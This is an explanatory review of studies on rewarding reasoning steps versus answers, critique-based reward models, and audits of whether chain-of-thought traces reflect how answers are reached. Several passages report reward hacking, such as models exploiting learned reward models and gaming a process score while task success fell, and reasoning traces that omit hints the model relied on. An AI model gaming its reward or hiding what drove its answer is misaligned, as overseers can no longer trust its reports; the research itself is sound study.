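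The result seems to contradict the earlier study, in which the two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only as the number of labels grew. But they measured the amount of supervision by the number of solutions rather than by cost, and labeling steps costs far more than checking answers.

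They also never trained the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment is evidence that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions, but it doesn't show what happens when another model is trained to get higher scores from that reward model. The same is true of *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), which used reward models to rank attempts at tasks that needed several tools, such as a web search followed by a calculation. Process reward models ranked a correct attempt first more often than outcome reward models did, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a model with further training.

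### Why reasoning models went back to rewarding answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without rewards for its steps. It was rewarded only for a right answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold a model back, so they let R1-Zero find its own. It began to check its work and try other approaches without any examples of how to do so.

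DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model to score either steps or answers in reasoning tasks. Its developers had seen models exploit learned reward models during long training runs, and retraining the reward model in response would have taken a lot of compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's development, adds that DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on. The developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

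With no reward on its reasoning steps, R1-Zero produced traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance. This is a process reward, but it only covers the language the steps are written in.

A model can game a process score used as its training target. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the score kept rising after the agents' success rate had peaked and begun to fall.

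Process reward models also added little when the only aim was a right answer. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared two reward models of the same size, one that scores steps and one that scores answers. When choosing among eight solutions, the step-level model was right 69.3% of the time and the answer-level model 68.9%, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. The step-level model was far better on a test of finding the first wrong step, scoring 78.3 against 38.9, but this hardly helped it choose answers.

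Some earlier process reward models had shifted toward judging final answers. Four that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Developers had tuned these models based on how well the models picked correct answers.

Several methods from 2026 rely mainly on an outside check and give step scores a smaller role. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to gate its step-level supervision, and describes naive reliance on process reward models as the main reward as problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step scorer with a program. Each operation available to the model has a declared input type and output type, and the program checks that every step conforms to them. Fluent writing can't affect the result, but the program catches only mistakes that break a declared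 rule.

### Right preferences with flawed critiques

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use a reward model that reads two responses, writes a critique and picks the one it judges better. They usually train it by rewarding picks that match a human's. As the answer formula showed, a correct pick between only two options is weak evidence of a sound process.

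Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a model's critique was flawed when it picked the same response as the human. The rate was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but its reason was that the first was better organized, and it said both were factually correct. The human had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

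On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the same researchers found that right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Flawed reasoning behind right answers is more common with harder problems and weaker models. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, and a substantial share contained wrong steps. That share grew with the difficulty of the problem. These solutions were not necessarily lucky guesses, since a model can correct a mistake before it answers.

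To reward better critiques, Wang and colleagues used data in which people had explained their preferences. A language model picked out the main points of the human critique and the reward model's critique and measured how far they overlapped. The reward was

- 0 for a wrong pick,
- 1 for a right pick with a poor match,
- 1 + λ for a right pick with a good match,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. (A badly formatted response earned −1.) A good critique earned nothing if the pick was wrong. When they dropped that rule, average accuracy fell by about half a point.

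Few data sets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the critique reward where none existed. This model had to keep learning during the training run, because the critiques changed and a fixed version grew less accurate. Rewarding critiques only where human ones existed, and rewarding only picks elsewhere, did worse than ignoring critiques, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals.

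Averaged over seven tests, the full method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it reports.) The gain is small but appears on every test. It was larger when the reward models were used to choose among eight attempts at each programming task. The model trained with critiques chose a correct program 86% of the time. The model trained only on picks did so 75% of the time, slightly less than the 77% that the programming model scored without any selection.

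The critiques also changed. The outcome-trained model often used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other model used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often.

### Two models that agree for different reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took a stricter approach to the same problem. They broke each human explanation into separate reasons, usually with GPT-5's help, and kept cases with three to seven reasons. A model then picked a response and listed its five main reasons. Another model counted how many of the human's reasons appeared in that list, matching each listed reason to at most one human reason.

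The researchers tested 19 models. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini matched the human's choice about equally often, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the human's reasons as o3 did. One case asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human and o3 both noted that one response left out the game's name and broke the limit. o3-mini also chose the other response, but it cited the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and didn't mention whether the advertisements kept to the limit.

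Like Hall and Novak, the two models agreed on a choice for different reasons. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means a model is hiding its aims to pass a test, and nothing here suggests that o3-mini was doing so.

The team trained the model on the product of two rewards, one for outcomes and one for reasons. The outcome reward was 1 or 0. The reward for reasons was higher when more of the model's reasons matched the human's and when the matches came earlier in the model's list. Suppose the human gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, 1 of the model's 1 reasons so far has matched, and at the second, 2 of 3 have. Adding these fractions and dividing by the human's four reasons gives a reward of (1 + 2/3)/4 = .42. If the model's second and third reasons matched instead, the reward would be .29.

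| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | Product | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters | Outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion parameters | Product | 87.1% | 82.0% |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences despite distracting style, and JudgeBench tests harder knowledge and reasoning questions. The larger model's biggest gain on JudgeBench was in code, from 76.2% to 95.2%, while its mathematics score stayed at 82.1%. Rewarding only the model's reasons failed because its choices began to contradict the reasons it had just given.

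### Is a missed reason a bad reason?

A critique counts as flawed here when it misses what a human said, but a model might notice a real fault that the human overlooked. The product reward would then give zero to a correct pick whose reasons are good but don't match the human's, the same as it gives a wrong pick. The sum that Wang, Wang and colleagues used would still give the correct pick 1.

The best models' scores give a practical reason for this worry. These models matched only about 40% of the human reasons, and it is hard to believe that most of their reasoning was bad. Some of the shortfall comes from the rules, since a list of five reasons can't cover seven. It would help to know how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would list.

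*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* provides some direct evidence that matching tracks quality. The researchers labeled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each critique's main points against the human critique, the result agreed with the researchers' label on 45 of them. When they asked Gemini directly whether each critique was correct, it got 36 right. An error rate of 4 in 49 is too low to explain why Gemini's own critiques failed 26% of the time, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. The labelers may also have seen the human critiques, which would favor matching.

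Better evidence comes from faults that can be recognized without knowing the human's reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to find reasons that consisted of praise for one response with no comparison to the other. These made up 18% of reasons before training and 62% after training on outcomes alone, but almost none after training on the product. Reasons that concerned only style, or that nobody could verify, also became more common under outcome-only training. So outcome-only training made the reasoning worse by these measures, although they too rely on a language model's labels.

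The benchmark gains also suggest that the human reasons are not arbitrary, since learning to match arbitrary reasons would be unlikely to improve picks on other tests. It is less clear how well the improvement in matching reasons carries over to other kinds of data. The share of human reasons matched rose from 25% to 37% on the kind of data used in training, but only from 24% to 25% on creative writing, though outcome-only training had lowered it to 17% there.

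### When rewarding the verdict improves step checking

In mathematics, rewarding a model only for correctly judging a solution's final answer can make it much better at checking the steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had models read a solution, reason in writing, mark each step as right or wrong, and then judge the final answer. Only that last judgment affected the reward. Training on 3,200 solutions raised one small Qwen model's score for finding the first wrong step from 63.8 to 77.7. A version that reasons longer before answering improved from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 scored by the Qwen team's much larger process reward model.

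They also proved a lower limit on how much the written thoughts must reveal about the steps:

I ≥ H₀ − h(e) − H₁.

I is the information, in bits, in the thoughts about which steps are right. H₀ is the uncertainty about the final answer after the model has read the solution but before it writes anything. e is how often the verdict is wrong, and h(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. H₁ is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone who knew which steps were right.

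Suppose half the solutions are right and no superficial cue shows which, so H₀ is 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, h(e) is .47 bits. If the steps fully determine whether a solution is right, H₁ is zero and the thoughts must contain at least .53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps still left half a bit of uncertainty, this minimum would fall to .03 bits. A cue that let the model judge most solutions at a glance would lower H₀ and could reduce the minimum to zero.

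The experiments broadly follow this pattern. When agents search the web or use other tools, they can fail a task because they left out a necessary action, even if no single step is clearly wrong. On such tasks, training on verdicts improved step checking by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. When the models had to give their labels without first writing out their reasoning, step checking improved by less than a point.

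Training on verdicts can also make models worse at checking steps in mathematics. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at judging answers, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions without locating the error. A version of the model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both and kept its gains. Outcome-only training probably harmed the preference judges' reasons in a similar way, since style and general impressions often predict which response a person will prefer.

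Rewarding a model for solving problems didn't teach it to check solutions. One model trained this way got slightly worse at finding wrong steps, scoring 62.8, down from 63.8. Better checking again did little to help models choose correct answers. The model that gained 25 points at finding wrong steps picked the right solution from eight 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that developers without step labels stop training when verdict accuracy levels off and the written thoughts start to get shorter. This helped limit the damage in their experiments.

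## Audits of written reasoning: errors in the steps and errors in the answer

A developer who rewards good steps assumes that mistakes in a trace lead to wrong answers, and that the model uses the trace to reach its answer. Either assumption can fail without the other. A loan officer's notes may contain a mistake that makes no difference to the decision, or they may be flawless but irrelevant because the officer decided before writing them. Researchers test the first assumption by finding mistakes in traces and checking which ones affected the answer. They test the second by changing a trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

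### Mistakes that never reach the answer

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces from five models answering mathematics, science and debate questions. Language models split each trace into steps, linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on, and judged whether the mathematical and scientific steps were correct. In the three reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a correct one.

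One reason is that the models checked their work about 19 times per trace while still working toward an answer. Explicit corrections raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. The same kind of correction let a trainee make many mistakes in a long calculation and still get the right result.

The links between steps describe how the text reads, which may differ from how the model computed its answer. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a measure of how much later text changed when the model could no longer attend to a given step. For one model's mathematics traces, this measure predicted the links barely better than assuming that every step depends on the nearest ones. So a wrong step that looks unused may still have influenced the answer.

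Mistakes look far more damaging in finished solutions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right one. Only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned about an amplitude, which also falls.

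In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models look for defects in 1,920 attempts by one model, Nemotron 3 Super, at 30 competition mathematics problems. The panel rated each defect neutral, minor, major or fatal. Attempts with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects, and attempts with right answers averaged 0.17. But right answers were four times as common, so the attempts that reached them contained nearly a quarter of all the fatal defects. That is surprising if a fatal defect is one that ruins the solution. The answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so luck explains few of these cases. Either the model recovered from the defect or the panel was mistaken, and Wang and colleagues caution that they have not validated the severity ratings.

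### Why the audits disagree

In *ReasoningFlow*, 14% of wrong steps led to a wrong answer, while in the physics audit 78% of solutions with a false step had a wrong answer. The first figure is a percentage of steps and the second is a percentage of solutions. The flawed physics solutions were also much shorter, typically 10 to 12 steps, while one model in *ReasoningFlow* averaged 456 steps per mathematics problem. Long reasoning contains many false starts that a short write-up leaves out.

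The definition of an error matters as much. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors in the reasoning behind right answers by the role each one played, which shows how the error rate falls as the definition gets stricter.

| Errors counted | Right answers with such an error | Share of all 154 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim | 24 | 16% |
| Excluding errors the model repaired or made while exploring | 16 | 10% |
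| Also excluding side claims | 9 | 6% |
| Only errors the argument depended on | 2 | 1% |

*Reasoning Jury*'s panel found a defect more serious than "neutral" in the working behind 33% of right answers. The panel read raw working that averaged 154 steps, so it had more false starts to flag. Some of its objections were probably also false alarms, since about a fifth of the steps flagged by a nearly identical panel on a test with human labels were correct.

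Human judges disagree too. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but that making a false claim along the way is. In a trial run, their annotators disagreed most about this distinction. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

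Examining only traces with wrong answers makes errors in the steps seem more harmful than they are. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined such traces and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. This sample excludes traces in which the model recovered from an early error and answered correctly.

### Judges who know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions. Without seeing the correct answer, the best of them, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. Several others did little better than chance. Giving the models the correct answer raised the share of errors they caught in solutions with wrong answers by 30 percentage points. It didn't help them catch errors in solutions with right answers, where the share fell by 8 points, within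 the margin of error.

The researchers then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a flawed solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the key contradicted a right answer, the share of sound solutions they flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

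*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that knowing the answer made no significant difference to checking steps in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models. A developer who gives the answer key to a model that scores steps may therefore again be rewarding correct answers rather than sound steps. The gap between .17 and 2.31 fatal defects may also partly reflect whether the answers were right, since a panel that can solve the problems may treat a defect as fatal because the answer is wrong.

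### Changing the trace and watching the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information from the question reaching the answer through the trace rather than bypassing it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could give biased answers and justify them without mentioning what had biased them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Training models to reason did not solve the problem. Reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time in 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited in Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

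More recent tests show that open-weight reasoning models usually recover from a damaged trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine such models and changed each trace at a single point. They inserted, for example, a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, then let the model continue. Most of the models still reached the right answer nearly every time, although early changes did more harm.

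The models often wrote "Wait" and then corrected the mistake, so they may have used the trace to recover rather than ignored it. The most consistently harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the meaning, so the answer evidently depended on the trace's style as well as its content. The paraphrase reduced expressions of doubt from 15% of sentences to about 8%, and seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces.

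The answer depends more on the trace when the task is harder. Jia and Mu altered one step in traces by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. This led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration doesn't explain the trend. They altered numbers in the mathematics traces and wording in the others, but altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. Gemma could probably solve the easy problems without its written steps.

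Both studies used only problems that the models had already solved. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out the effect of this choice. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit to the trace. The estimate from solved problems exceeds the estimate from all problems by

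Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

Suppose a model solves all of 60 easy problems and half of 40 hard ones, and responds properly to edits on 80% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not it solved them. The rate of proper responses is 64% across all 100 problems but 70% among the solved ones. With the model GLM-5.3, Pan and Pan found a difference of 7.4 points on arithmetic problems. The bias could go in the opposite direction in Jia and Mu's tests, where dependence on the trace rose with difficulty, so leaving out unsolved problems may have made the trace look less important than it was.

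Some tests that edit a model's written reasoning may mostly measure whether the model copies the last line. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model gave the right answer 95% of the time when it received wrong steps followed by the right answer, but only 40% of the time when it received correct steps followed by a wrong answer.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a stricter test, which inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. The reasoning and the answer had to agree, both with and without the insertion, unless the model explained the change. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the model departed from the inserted argument without explaining why. The pass rate was 24% in programming, 28% in mathematics and 70% in legal questions.

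A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer also fails the test, because its conclusion hasn't changed. So the results don't mean that half of all traces have no effect on the answer. One of the study's more worrying results is that in two model families, adding reinforcement learning for right answers after supervised training lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Part of the drop could come from models getting better at rejecting bad arguments.

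Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness (a correlation of .09) after accounting for differences between models and tasks. They note that safeguards on closed models make it hard for outsiders to edit those models' traces, so there is less evidence of this kind about the strongest models.

### Training on traces from other problems

Editing a trace shows whether a trained model relies on it. Researchers can also train a model on traces that it couldn't sensibly rely on. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find routes through mazes. One group learned from the solutions alone. A second also learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a route. A third trained on the same mazes and routes, but with each maze paired with the A\* trace from a different maze.

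On mazes without loops, the model trained on solutions alone found a correct route 10% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on correct traces and 83% for the one trained on traces swapped in from other mazes. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the one trained on correct traces (89% against 56%). A program that checked every search step found no valid traces from any of the models trained on swapped ones. Writing something before the answer clearly helped, even when it wasn't about the maze being solved.

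Valmeekam and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct routes. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. On the mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, and the traces remained almost entirely valid. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make those answers less likely to come with valid traces, but it doesn't always.

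*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team with two of the same researchers, found that training on irrelevant traces worked poorly for long problems. The team trained small models on artificial school-style mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. A model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems of the lengths it had trained on, but most of its successes were on short problems, and it solved only 20% of problems with fifteen operations. On problems with twenty or more, it scored about 17%, barely above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. Models trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83% on the same problems.

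So an irrelevant trace was enough only for problems the model could solve without a relevant one, which fits what Jia and Mu found. The maze results fit less well, because the models trained on swapped traces mostly kept their advantage on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

An invalid trace can still contain useful work. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on clean traces and another on traces with a tenth of the words scrambled. The second model did as well as the first, though none of its own traces passed the check. On the hardest problems, the model trained on clean traces also gave invalid traces for 31.6% of its right answers. It solved 58% of those problems, so at least 30% of its invalid traces on them ended in a right answer. Some of these right answers were probably luck, since there are only 23 possible answers.

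Work on larger pretrained models also suggests that the content of reasoning traces matters. *EntroCoT* (2026) found that training on traces with right answers but wrong steps hurt performance. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models learned more from other models' traces with wrong answers than from human-written solutions, but many steps in the wrong-answer traces were correct. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) found that wordier traces with the same content usually raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, and the gain depended on the quality of the extra words.

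### How far a reward on the trace can reach

Supervising a trace supervises the decision process only as far as the answer depends on the trace. Suppose loan officers make a mistake in 10% of their notes, and a mistake in the notes leads to a wrong decision 40% of the time, which is about the rate for Gemma on hard reasoning tasks. Perfect notes would then prevent wrong decisions in 4% of cases. At Gemma's rate on school mathematics, the figure would be only 0.4%. Training could achieve more if it also improved whatever else the decision depends on, but you couldn't tell from the notes alone whether it had.

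A developer can estimate this limit before collecting step labels by corrupting steps on tasks like those the model will be used for and counting how often the answer changes. The developer also has to decide which mistakes to penalize. If most wrong steps don't affect the answer, as in *ReasoningFlow*, penalizing every wrong step mainly penalizes harmless ones. It could also teach the model to write tidier traces that express less doubt, and in the paraphrasing experiment, traces with less doubt led to more wrong answers.
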